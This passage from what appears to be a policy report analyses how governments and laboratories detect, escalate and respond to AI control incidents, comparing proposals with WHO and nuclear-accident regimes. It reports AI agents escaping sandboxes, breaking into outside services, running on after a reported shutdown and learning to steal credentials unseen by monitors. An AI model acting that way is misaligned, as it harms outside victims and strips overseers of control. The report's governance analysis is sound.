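American and British officials have to use powers designed for other fields. A US agency can issue a subpoena when investigating a possible breach of consumer law, and Britain's data protection regulator can demand information if personal data is involved. Neither power helps much if an agent has neither misused personal data nor broken consumer law. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and assist the police. Those logs would show which addresses an agent contacted, but probably not what it had read or written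 beforehand.

### When a sandbox leaks

A developer whose sandbox fails generally has no legal duty to warn others who run the same test. In July 2026, the warning came through the news instead. The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google for AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure.

The same news did not prevent AISI's incident, which began four days after OpenAI had admitted its role in the attack. AISI had a reason for allowing internet access, and a break-out from a closed sandbox may not have seemed relevant to a test that didn't use one. But someone has to decide deliberately whether it is relevant, and news coverage doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding.

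The ordinary practice of reporting software flaws to the maker covers part of the gap. When OpenAI's agents took over an internal service in early July, OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes the software, which could then repair it for every customer. But a repair fixes only one flaw, and other laboratories don't learn from it that their own agents may be looking for others.

### When it is time to test again

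Anthropic added a new hacking exercise after Mythos 5's misbehaviour, but it did so voluntarily and decided what the exercise would contain. The AI Act requires providers to assess risks continuously, as Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, pointed out in an interview (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). That duty should lead a provider to take account of past failures, although a regulator would find it hard to prove that a particular failure made a particular test necessary.

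China's 2023 rules are more specific, but within a narrow field. A provider that finds its model producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model (for example, by further training) and tell the authorities.

Japan's AI safety institute has approached the connection by starting with what responders will need when something goes wrong. In its framework, the institute assumes that incidents are inevitable and makes observability (whether people can see what a system is doing) and controllability (whether they can contain it) criteria for evaluating the system. Under these criteria, the online shop would have to show, before its refund agent handled any money, that staff could trace a wrong payment and cut the agent off without closing the whole shop.

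### The American practices of 16 October 2026

The closest thing to a single procedure that joins the tools is the US guidance on control incidents from NIST, the NSA and CISA. ExecutiveGov reports that it partly carries out a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 to build AI into existing incident-response methods. Its ten practices follow an incident through five stages. The examples in the table come from the account in National Law Review:

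| Stage | Practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Restrict the channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights |
| Prepare | 2. Get people ready | Hold drills, and start a run only when senior leaders accept its risks |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Define in advance what each agent may do |
| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitors | Treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it |
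| Respond | 5. Keep and analyse evidence | Save the model's weights, the logs and the actions that the controls refused |
| Respond | 6. Stop the activity | Shut down the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see if the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Send their responders timelines and transcripts |
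| Report | 9. Notify the government | Meet legal duties, then volunteer details of incidents and near misses |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Publish what others can use, as early as feasible |

A company that followed all ten would connect four of the five tools. Its engineers would use the logs to reconstruct what the agent did, replay those actions against the repaired sandbox, and send the transcript to whoever owned the network the agent entered. The government would receive an account focused on why the agent strayed. Model access agreements play a smaller part, although the agencies want independent outsiders to check a company's controls and monitors.

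Several of the practices address mistakes that developers made in 2026. In July, OpenAI repaired the service its agents had taken over and restarted its hacking evaluations two days later. If staff had first replayed the agents' behaviour, they might have seen that the message board mattered more than the flaw. The agencies also want humans to verify the key facts of an investigation and models from a different family to cross-check them. METR had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which that model took part.

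The least familiar recommendation is that developers use "training-safe recovery" after an incident during training. This means restarting in a way that neither rewards the original behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time. For example, penalising a model each time a monitor catches it stealing a password may teach it to stop stealing, or to steal in ways the monitor misses. How to achieve the recovery the agencies call for remains a research problem.

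An agent can cause a control incident by compromising an implicit policy, so a developer can't excuse an agent that emailed strangers by saying that nobody had forbidden it. An event counts as a near miss if it created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

In another respect the definition is narrow, because it excludes actions an agent takes on an attacker's instructions, including those caused by a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) planted in the model. This suits researchers who want to know how often agents misbehave on their own, but it is awkward for staff handling an emergency, who may not learn until the end of the investigation whether anyone was directing the agent.

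NIST may eventually cover both kinds of case in one guide. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering revising its general incident guide to include one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The guide's last two revisions came in 2012 and 2025, according to a timeline in Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

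The document's other large omission is the outside victims. Parnes counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that the true total is probably more than 80 and that about half reached an outside party. This is one person's tally, but it gives an idea of how many organisations might need help. None of the known victims was training or testing an agent when it was hit, so none belonged to the document's main audience. Under the practices, a developer should cancel any stolen credentials it controls, but a victim such as a hospital has to cancel its own passwords once it knows which ones the agent took.

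The practices are voluntary, and the agencies state that they are not legal guidance. According to an analysis in National Law Review, they are nevertheless likely to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. Voluntary standards do sometimes become requirements in practice, and insurers can impose them sooner than legislatures. But the analysis also includes advice that companies run incident investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate, to protect confidentiality. A company that followed this advice might investigate properly but share less about the investigation.

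### Who carries information between organisations

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, which its member companies signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, such as tricks that defeat their safeguards; threats to models, such as a group trying to steal one; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as designing new evaluations or preparing for incidents. One company could therefore use what another learned in its sandbox to design its own next test.

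It is less clear whether a sandbox failure fits the three categories. A flaw in the isolation software is not a weakness in the model, although an agent's skill at exploiting it would probably count as a dangerous capability. The agreement is voluntary and began as a pilot among six companies, a group that does not include AISI, METR, Hugging Face or any Chinese developer. The Forum reports concrete safety improvements from the first year but gives no figures or examples. It wants to bring in other developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

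Governments have a cybersecurity channel that partly overlaps with AI incident reporting. CISA's playbook (2025) explains how the companies, federal agencies and foreign partners in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative can voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and flaws, and what CISA will do with it. This channel would be well suited to reports of an agent breaking into a bank, but might not cover an agent that filed false visa applications on a public website.

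The network of national AI institutes is the intergovernmental body most likely to be mistaken for an oversight authority. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member, and its AI channel with the US is separate.

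The network's new name describes its work accurately. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists principles the members agree on, such as setting a clear objective for each evaluation, reporting uncertainty and making results repeatable. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, covering how to draw out a model's best performance and keep suitable logs. If Canadian and Japanese testers follow the same method, each can use the other's results without repeating the work.

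None of this gives the network power over anyone. Its announcements describe no right to demand a model, no duty to pass on an incident report and no procedure for an emergency. Members also have different purposes. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), one American purpose is to "counter authoritarian influence", which would make it hard to turn the network into a channel that China also used. In early 2026, even friendly governments had not yet settled how much evaluators should disclose. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or cheat on a test.

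Few countries could reliably supply such a channel with reports anyway. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Because it relied on public information, the assessment could have missed confidential channels, though these would be of little use to a foreign hospital that doesn't know they exist.

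### How weak connections add up

Suppose an agent enters a hospital's network, as in the Swiss case. For the authorities to help, someone has to detect the intrusion, the logs have to show what happened, the company has to report it, the report has to reach an office with enough power, and that office has to act. Suppose these steps succeed with chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. The chance that all five succeed is:

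0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.27

Each step works more often than it fails, but the whole chain works only about 27% of the time. Perfect detection would raise that to 30%, while raising the chance of escalation from 60% to 90% would raise it to 41%. A government that can fund only one improvement should therefore look for its weakest step, which may not be the most researched one.

These figures are invented, and the multiplication assumes that the steps fail independently, which real steps don't. A company with poor logs is probably slow to report as well, and a frightening incident may make everyone work faster. In 100 incidents, the five chances imply 10, 10, 30, 40 and 20 failures. If these overlap as much as possible, they affect only 40 incidents and the chain works 60% of the time. If they overlap as little as possible, they affect all 100 and the chain never works.

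### Are loose layers enough?

Defenders of the present arrangements can fairly reply that the calculation follows only one chain when several exist. If a developer misses a problem, the victim, an outside researcher or a volunteer code reviewer may notice it. Three independent chains that each work 27% of the time would give a 61% chance that at least one works. This overlap helped in 2026 without anyone having to design a system for it. Hugging Face detected an attack that OpenAI had missed, and a GitHub maintainer rejected malicious code that AISI's barriers had let through.

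Loosely connected layers of oversight also have no single point of failure. If every country had relied on one international laboratory for testing, a dispute like the one that interrupted Britain's access could have stopped testing everywhere. Separate bodies can also disagree. AISI and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra opposite rankings, where a single authority might have published only one, and the two together were more informative than either alone.

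Virkkunen has made a legal version of this case. In August she said that the EU regards loss of human control as one of the most serious security risks, that its rules take this risk into account, and that foreign companies pay attention to those rules. In October, as TVN24 reports, she said the AI Act is meant to keep untested and dangerous systems off the market, and predicted that countries now unwilling to regulate AI would soon change their minds. If she is right, Europe already has the central part of a coordinated system, and the looser arrangements around it will tighten as other countries regulate.

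But she also said that some developers had been unable to control their own services, and that the most advanced models were becoming harder to evaluate. An authority in that position needs to hear about failures promptly. The Act requires such reports mainly for models on the EU market and for harms that are already serious, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell was behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

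The argument from overlap holds for detection, where additional observers help. It is weaker for the steps that follow, because the chains tend to share them. The victim, the researcher and the developer may each raise an alarm separately, but often only the developer can identify the agent and shut down its other copies. If the three chains in the example share their escalation and action steps, the chance of success falls from 61% to 44%, and no number of additional observers could raise it above 48%.

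Overlap also doesn't guarantee speed. Australia learned of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. The delay seems to have done little harm because the portal held only statistics, but a hospital whose records were offline could not have waited that long. Governments could connect much of what is already there without merging the existing bodies. They could require that the victim be sent a short first notice, give the authority that receives a report the right to have the logs preserved, and make each laboratory name a person who must compare failures elsewhere with the tests in progress.

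## When does an AI failure need a multinational response, and who decides?

A short notice to the victim and a right to preserve logs would help with most AI incidents, and one country can usually arrange both. Other governments need to get involved only when that country can't contain the failure alone.

### Many countries, or no single country

Suppose online shops in France, Canada and Japan each discover in the same week that the AI agents handling their refunds have been overpaying customers. If each shop set up its own agent badly, each country's regulator can deal with its case separately. If all three agents run on one model and a faulty update caused the overpayments, each shop can switch off its own agent, but only the developer can repair the model. Shops elsewhere may not know yet that they have the same problem.

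A single country can't contain a flaw in a model that people use worldwide, or an agent running on servers abroad, where its authorities have no power to switch the agent off. Another state might also mistake some failures for an attack. If an American laboratory's agent escaped from a test and probed China's electricity grid, engineers in Beijing would see an intrusion from an American address, and nothing in their logs would prove that nobody had ordered it. Even if the agent did no damage, China's response could be dangerous.

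Governments need an escalation threshold that only these cases meet. An escalation threshold is the condition at which an incident passes to a higher authority or to other states. Gomez and Machado make a detailed proposal in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, which summarises a framework based on the law as of April 2026.

### Eight steps to a decision

An assessor using the framework works through eight steps and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to act together. "Alert" means other countries or developers should offer help or check their own systems. "Discard" leaves the matter to national authorities.

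| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help to cause the incident? | If not, discard. If unclear, continue and investigate |
| 2 | Is the field in scope? | The framework excludes none, though some laws exclude military use |
| 3 | Has AI given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen a dangerous model's weights, or can the developer not confirm that it can stop the system? | Escalate at once |
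| 4 | Do other recent incidents share its cause? | If so, assess their combined harm |
| 5 | Has any recognised type of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate |
| 6 | Has it harmed two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that needs action abroad? | Escalate |
| 7 | Has it done irreversible harm with consequences for other countries? | Escalate |
| 8 | Was it a near miss that could have been severe and could happen to other developers? | Alert |

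Step 3 departs most from existing law because it applies before anyone is hurt. California's law, by contrast, counts the theft of a model as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death or injury. Gomez and Machado argue that in the cases step 3 covers, there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from cause to harm. For example, a developer may notice that someone has stolen a copy of its model but never learn that a criminal used the copy in an attack six months later.

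Step 6 seems too broad. Confirmed harm in two countries, however slight, is enough to escalate, so a refund agent overcharging one customer in France and another in Belgium would qualify. A minimum level of harm at this step would better serve the framework's stated purpose of involving other countries only where a national response falls short.

None of the steps deals directly with an event that looks like an attack. If China's defences stopped the American agent and the laboratory shut it down, there would be no harm to measure and nothing left to contain. The assessor would probably reach step 8 and issue an alert, although the urgent task would be to tell Beijing that the intrusion was an accident. Having the assessor also ask whether another state could mistake the event for a deliberate act would close this gap.

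The framework's designers tried it on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, including one in which state-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against targets in several countries. Two led to alerts, and three were discarded. One of the discarded cases involved a military targeting system, which the designers treated as out of scope even though the framework excludes no field. The test exposed this gap, but it can't show how often the framework would be wrong in use, because it covered only ten cases and the designers chose them.

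### Adding small incidents together

Step 4 is meant to catch harm that is too small to notice in any single incident. Incidents count as related if they share one of three kinds of cause:

| Shared cause | Example | Time window |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The same model or software component | About 30 days |
| Contextual | The same kind of use, such as companion chatbots | About 60 days |
| Capability | The same behaviour in different models, such as flattering users | About 90 days |

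The windows are longer where evidence is likely to be spread across several companies. In the earlier example of 500 shops that each overcharged customers by 4,000 euros, an assessor would treat the losses as one incident worth two million euros. EU law requires something similar of banks, which must combine computer failures that share a cause and occur within a six-month period. A bank only has to search its own records, but someone would have to receive reports from all the shops to connect their losses.

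Fixed windows can also close too soon. Several incidents in the tests belonged to a Russian influence campaign, and investigators linked some of them months or years later. According to Gomez and Machado, such campaigns produced no signal in any developer's systems, and only intelligence work and journalism exposed them. An assessor should be able to reopen a closed window when new evidence appears, which the framework doesn't yet provide for.

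Some harms occur continuously. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Since people use ChatGPT all over the world, step 6 could call for escalation every day, and governments would soon ignore the alerts. Gomez and Machado instead propose agreeing on a baseline and escalating when the rate changes sharply. If 0.07% of users normally showed such signs and the figure rose to 0.14% after an update, the increase would count as the incident. This is sensible, but whoever sets the baseline also decides how much harm counts as normal, and each developer currently sets its own.

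### What each party has to know

A trigger works only if the person responsible for applying it can see the relevant facts, and those facts are scattered:

| What the assessor needs to know | Who is likely to know | What they often don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone stole the weights or the developer lost control | The developer | What happened to people outside the company |
| How bad the harm is and whether it is permanent | The victim and its government | Which model was involved and where else it is running |
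| Whether several companies' models share a fault | A central body, if all of them report to it | The details that companies keep private |
| Whether a foreign state is behind a campaign | Intelligence agencies and sometimes journalists | What the developers' logs contain |
| Whether the affected country can cope alone | That country's government | How its capacity compares with what the incident demands |

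The wording of a trigger can also delay a response. The EU's AI Act counts an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident. A lawyer might need weeks to decide whether a job-ranking tool had caused such an infringement. Gomez and Machado propose measurable substitutes that officials agree on beforehand. A substitute for the job-ranking tool could be a sudden doubling of the rejection rate for applicants over 50.

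### How public health does it

Governments already have a working escalation system for disease. The International Health Regulations (2005, since amended) bind almost every country, and Annex 2 sets out when a country must inform the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. According to WHO's *Reporting events*, officials ask whether an event seriously affects public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a significant risk of spreading abroad, and whether it carries a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours.

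Officials don't need to know the cause first. They also skip the questions for smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, new subtypes of human influenza and SARS, which are listed in the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*. An AI assessor would similarly escalate immediately at step 3.

The 24 hours for notifying WHO begin when officials finish their assessment, which WHO expects to take no more than 48 hours. A country that learns of an outbreak on Monday morning can therefore notify WHO on Thursday morning and still be on time. WHO (2023) compiled proposals to write the 48-hour limit into Article 6 of the Regulations, including one backed by India, New Zealand and the US. The amended article, as reproduced by the Council of the European Union, still sets a deadline only for the notification.

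Governments may add their own steps within that deadline. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires officials to get the health department's approval before notifying WHO, even of a confirmed case of a listed disease. But they may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO before a laboratory confirms it.

WHO's Director-General decides whether a notified event is an emergency, after consulting the affected countries and, normally, a committee of experts. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) announced an emergency on 17 May 2026, when Ebola was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The Director-General declared it before convening the committee, which no Director-General had done before, according to WHO (2026). The committee met two days later and agreed with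 him.

The rules let WHO quickly declare the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo an emergency on thin evidence, but they couldn't make up for doctors noticing the outbreak late. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo* (2026) reports that by 16 May one Congolese province had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, but only eight laboratory-confirmed cases. WHO didn't wait for more confirmations, but the virus had already reached Uganda's capital, and WHO believed the outbreak might be larger than the figures showed. Three months later the committee advised that it was still an emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), and WHO (2026) was still updating its recommendations in late November.

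Countries also have a reason not to report outbreaks, because others may close their borders to them. WHO advised against border closures in May, partly because they push travellers towards unofficial crossings that are harder to monitor. The encyclopaedia article *International Health Regulations* cites seven reviews that attributed the slowness of an earlier Ebola response partly to poor compliance with the Regulations. A government that reported a failure by its leading AI company would face a similar risk, since other countries might ban the company's models.

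### Severity and urgency in nuclear accidents

A country's duty to report a nuclear accident to other countries does not depend on the accident's severity rating. Under a convention adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, a country must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of an accident whose radiation could cross a border, even if its effects at home are mild. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from an anomaly at level 1 to a major accident at level 7, came later and helps officials explain events to the public.

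Keeping warnings separate from severity ratings matters because ratings take time. Japanese authorities first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4 and raised it to level 7 a month later. If neighbouring countries had been entitled to a warning only at level 5, the initial rating would have delayed that warning. An AI severity scale could help journalists and ministers compare incidents, but it would be a poor way to decide when to first warn another government.

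### Two tests of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the US, so the breach of July 2026 could pass for a domestic matter. But developers around the world download models from Hugging Face. The four health questions need slight changes to fit the case: "public health" becomes harm to people or systems, and "travel or trade restrictions" becomes the risk that other countries will block AI products or services. The answers also depend on when someone asks:

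| Question | 16 July, when Hugging Face went public | End of August, after the investigations |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalation framework** | | |
| Can the developer stop the agents? | Nobody outside OpenAI knew who the developer was | Doubtful until at least 29 July |
| Do recent incidents share the cause? | None known | Yes, two at OpenAI in the previous 30 days |
| Is the harm severe? | Unclear | Probably level 3 of 5 |
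| Does containing it need action abroad? | Unclear | No |
| Could it happen to other developers? | Yes | Yes |
| **Health questions, adapted** | | |
| Is the harm serious? | Unclear | Arguable |
| Is it unusual? | Yes | Yes |
| Could it spread abroad? | Yes, through stolen credentials or altered files | Less likely, as the attack was over |
| Might other countries block products or services? | Possibly | Possibly |

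Two of the health questions would have had clear yes answers on 16 July, so the US would have had to notify. It would have had 48 hours to assess the event and 24 more to report it, making the notice due on 19 July, a day before the two companies connected their investigations. Hugging Face could have supplied everything the assessors would have needed.

The framework's result is less certain. On a strict reading, step 3 calls for immediate escalation because no developer had confirmed that it could stop the agents. On a looser reading, the developer could still have had control even though outsiders couldn't identify it, so the case leads to an alert at step 8. Even OpenAI might have struggled to say whether it had control, because a version of the research model was still running days after the reported shutdown.

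By the end of August, the two tests diverge in a different way. Only one of the health questions gets a firm yes, because most of them concern a danger that is still spreading. The framework still supports an alert, because the same kind of escape could happen at other laboratories. Its 30-day window would also connect the breach to OpenAI's warnings of 27 June and 4 July, but not to the first warning, in late May.

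The Medicare breach shows a weakness in the health questions. Only OpenAI could explain what had entered the Australian server, yet the event was probably not serious and wasn't spreading, so the question of whether it was unusual might have been the only one answered yes. The framework handles this better because it treats a need for information held abroad as grounds for an alert. The health questions are the better first filter, since a victim can answer them within hours, but they need a fifth question about whether essential facts or controls are in another country.

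### How sure does a government have to be?

A government that waits for certainty will usually warn others too late, and one that reports every oddity will waste their time. The balance depends on two amounts: the cost of a false alarm, *C*, and the harm that early notice would avoid if the event proved serious, *H*. A government should notify when the chance that the event is serious, *p*, satisfies:

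*p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose a false alarm costs 20 million euros in staff time and interrupted business, and early notice of a serious event would avoid 1,000 million euros of harm. The threshold is 20/1,000, or 2%. If 100 events each had exactly that chance of being serious, notifying others of all of them would cost 2,000 million and save about 2,000 million on the two real ones. Above 2%, notification pays. (This counts the cost of an alert every time. If it arises only when the alarm is false, the threshold is 1.96%.)

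The threshold depends on how much a false alarm costs and how much harm early notice avoids. If every notice led other countries to ban the model, a false alarm might cost 200 million and the threshold would rise to 20%. It would also rise to 20% if the recipients could do so little that early notice avoided only 100 million of harm. For the agent in China's electricity grid, where a misunderstanding could lead to armed conflict, early notice might avoid 100,000 million of harm, and the threshold would fall to 0.02%.

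The same calculation justifies having two steps, because declaring an emergency disrupts far more than sending a confidential notice. If a mistaken declaration costs 300 million, whoever declares should be at least 30% sure, compared with only 2% for a country sending a notice. However, when events are near the 2% line, about 49 in 50 notices will be false alarms. An office that has read 49 of them may not look closely at the fiftieth, in which case early notice prevents less harm than the calculation assumes.

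### Who could declare an emergency?

The country where the harm occurs has the strongest reason to raise the alarm. It can describe the damage and doesn't need to protect the developer. But it may not know that an AI agent was involved, as Australia didn't for 84 days. A harmed country could also exaggerate an incident to hurt a rival country's company.

The developer's home country can get the facts faster and has legal power over the company, but its incentives are worse. If it bears the whole 20-million-euro cost of a false alarm, while 900 of the 1,000 million euros of avoided harm would have fallen on other countries, its threshold for issuing a warning is a 20/100, or 20%, chance of the event. It would therefore stay silent about events with a chance of between 2% and 20%, even though the world as a whole would gain from a warning. For the most advanced models, that country would usually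 be the US, whose AI testing centre is also tasked with guarding American technology against foreign regulation.

An expert panel would be harder to accuse of protecting a national industry. It would still depend on companies and governments for evidence, and states would argue over its members. It would also take time to convene. The Ebola committee took two days, which was quick, but OpenAI's agents carried out their whole attack on Hugging Face in about the same time.

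The head of an international institution could decide within hours, as WHO's Director-General did. The objection is that one person would hold a power that could cost a company billions, while facing heavy pressure from the governments that fund the institution. No AI body, including the network of national AI institutes, has such a power today.

Regional bodies could also act. IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026) reports that in May, Africa's public health agency was considering its own continental declaration on Ebola. The EU has a network for large cyber incidents that one member state can't handle or that significantly affect at least two. A second body able to declare an emergency would help if the first is slow or under pressure, but conflicting declarations would leave companies unsure whose instructions to follow.

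The best arrangement would probably divide the work among countries, the head of an international institution and a panel. Either country could notify the institution, and neither could block the other's notice. The head would declare an emergency, and the panel would have to confirm or cancel that decision within a few days. A fast decision came before a more careful one with Ebola as well. The institution should also be able to act on a report from a victim. WHO may already consider reports from sources other than governments, though it has to ask the country concerned to verify them. Allowing victims to report would have let Hugging Face start the process in July 2026 on the day it publicly disclosed the incident, even if the US government had preferred to wait.

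## What would a multinational response have to be able to do?

After an emergency is declared, responders still have to reach the right people at the developer, find and stop every running copy of the AI agent, keep the evidence, and help countries that lack specialists. Governments have done similar work after nuclear accidents, plane crashes, cyberattacks and bank failures, with mixed results.

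### A phone that someone answers

Every country needs an office that other governments can reach at any hour, staffed by people who can wake up ministers and company executives. Incident reports don't guarantee this. OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare breach to a public mailbox, and the agency that received it took five days to pass it to Australia's cybersecurity specialists.

Governments created such a network for nuclear accidents in 1986. The treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires a country to notify other states "forthwith" if radiation from an accident could endanger them. Each party must name a contact point that is always available. The first notice need only give the nature, time and place of the accident. The country sends details as it learns them, and these may include an assumed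 cause, so a government can't wait for investigators to finish. The treaty took effect a month after its adoption and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

A first notice about an AI agent could be equally short. It would include the model's name, what the agent was doing and when it began, the network addresses involved, and whether the developer could stop it. People in the network of national AI institutes would understand such a message, but the network has published no procedure for sending one at night.

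The main weakness of the nuclear treaty is that it relies on the responsible country to report its own accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, call the release probably the largest accidental one ever from civilian reprocessing of nuclear fuel. Atmospheric models traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied any involvement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked 43 countries about the release, and none reported an event that could explain it. The treaty sets no penalty for failing to report, and although it provides for arbitration, a country can opt out.

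### Showing that it was not an attack

Other countries still learned a good deal about the ruthenium. According to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*, the IAEA's emergency centre formally asked European monitoring networks for their measurements. Hopp and colleagues later analysed an air filter from Vienna and found that its mixture of ruthenium isotopes matched spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian reactor and did not fit the production of plutonium for weapons. Without Russia's help, outsiders could therefore make a good case that the source was civilian, but it took them more than two and a half years.

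An AI agent leaves much less for outsiders to measure. If an American laboratory's agent enters China's electricity grid, the agent's instructions and written reasoning are in the laboratory's logs. The US government would have to reassure the Chinese government with evidence held by a private company, and the Chinese government would have reason to suspect that somebody had edited it.

Log fingerprints held by an outside auditor could answer that suspicion, but they wouldn't prove that no intelligence officer had given an order by another route. Independent evaluators could make the account more credible, as METR did for OpenAI, but China might not trust an American organisation. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), suggests that countries such as Singapore and Switzerland could offer neutral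 venues in a crisis. It also calls for emergency back-channels between governments, modelled on the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

Governments are likely to share least when the military is involved, which is when other states will be most afraid. After a deadly explosion at a Russian naval testing range in 2019, a deputy foreign minister said that sharing data from Russia's radiation monitoring stations was "entirely voluntary". ABC News reports that the international body collecting the data agreed that states were not obliged to share it. In such a case, switching the agent off at the victim's request might calm people more than evidence they don't believe.

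### Stopping every copy

Up to three kinds of company may have to act to stop an agent. The firm that uses it can cancel its accounts, the cloud company can turn off the machines it runs on, and the developer can cut off access to the model. Any one of these steps may not be enough if the agent has stolen other accounts or moved to another cloud. Good logs help responders find copies of the agent. This is difficult even inside one company. OpenAI found a version of its research model running six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down.

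Across borders, responders also have no agreed way to describe the agent to every company and no legal basis for acting on a foreign request. If a Korean official phones an American cloud company and asks it to shut down an agent, the company's staff have to decide whether the caller is genuine and whether a customer could sue them for complying.

Computer emergency teams come closest to doing this work today. The first one opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) spread across the early internet. When another worm spread the next year, separate teams had trouble coordinating, and in 1990 they founded an international forum called FIRST. Its members can exchange technical details within hours because many of them already know one another. They can generally warn and advise, but not give orders.

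Wilkinson and colleagues credit this kind of expert network with much of the successful response to WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers around the world in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. The response also involved a lot of luck, because the British researcher who largely stopped the spread did so by registering a web address he had found in the code, without knowing that this would stop it. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

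The EU has added a political level above its technical teams. Its network of national cyber crisis authorities, EU-CyCLONe, assembles a shared picture of a large incident and helps ministers prepare decisions. It can't order a company to turn off a server. Its remit is cybersecurity, so it would cover an agent that broke into a power company but probably not one that gave dangerous medical advice in ten countries.

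Central banks have gone further than exchanging information. During the financial crisis of 2007–08, the US Federal Reserve agreed to supply other central banks with dollars in exchange for their own currencies. Six central banks made these agreements permanent in 2013. When markets seized up in March 2020, they could announce joint action on a Sunday because the agreements were already in place.

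Developers and cloud companies could sign a similar agreement, promising to act first on a verified emergency request and settle any liability afterwards. There are two reasons for caution about the comparison. Central banks control the money they lend, whereas governments mostly don't run AI models. Also, most countries have no permanent arrangement with the Federal Reserve, so the system protects its members far better than it protects other countries.

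### Keeping the evidence

A company in one country may delete logs that investigators in another country need. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime deals with part of this problem. Each party must keep a contact point available 24 hours a day. Parties can ask one another to have computer data preserved for at least 60 days, which gives them time to formally request the data itself.

Police could probably use the treaty in the first hours of an AI incident, when it looks like an ordinary hack. But the treaty deals with crime, and its offences require intent. If investigators conclude that nobody intended the intrusion, further requests for evidence have a weaker legal basis, even though the evidence matters just as much.

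AI investigators also need the exact version of the model, which a developer may be unwilling to send abroad. The investigators could instead send their tests to the developer and have an independent person watch the developer's staff run them. Model access agreements could include this arrangement, though the published ones concentrate on testing.

### Helping countries without specialists

The *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), the companion treaty to the nuclear notification convention, lets a country ask for help even if the accident began elsewhere. Other parties must promptly say whether they can help and on what terms. They also tell the IAEA in advance, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could lend.

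The treaty settles several questions that could otherwise delay a rescue. The country asking for help directs the work on its own territory, while the visiting team keeps its own supervisor. Both sides protect confidential information. The visiting team is immune from local courts for what it does on the job, and the host handles claims for damage the team causes, except in cases of wilful misconduct. A country can opt out of the rules on immunity and liability when it joins. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lists 131 parties.

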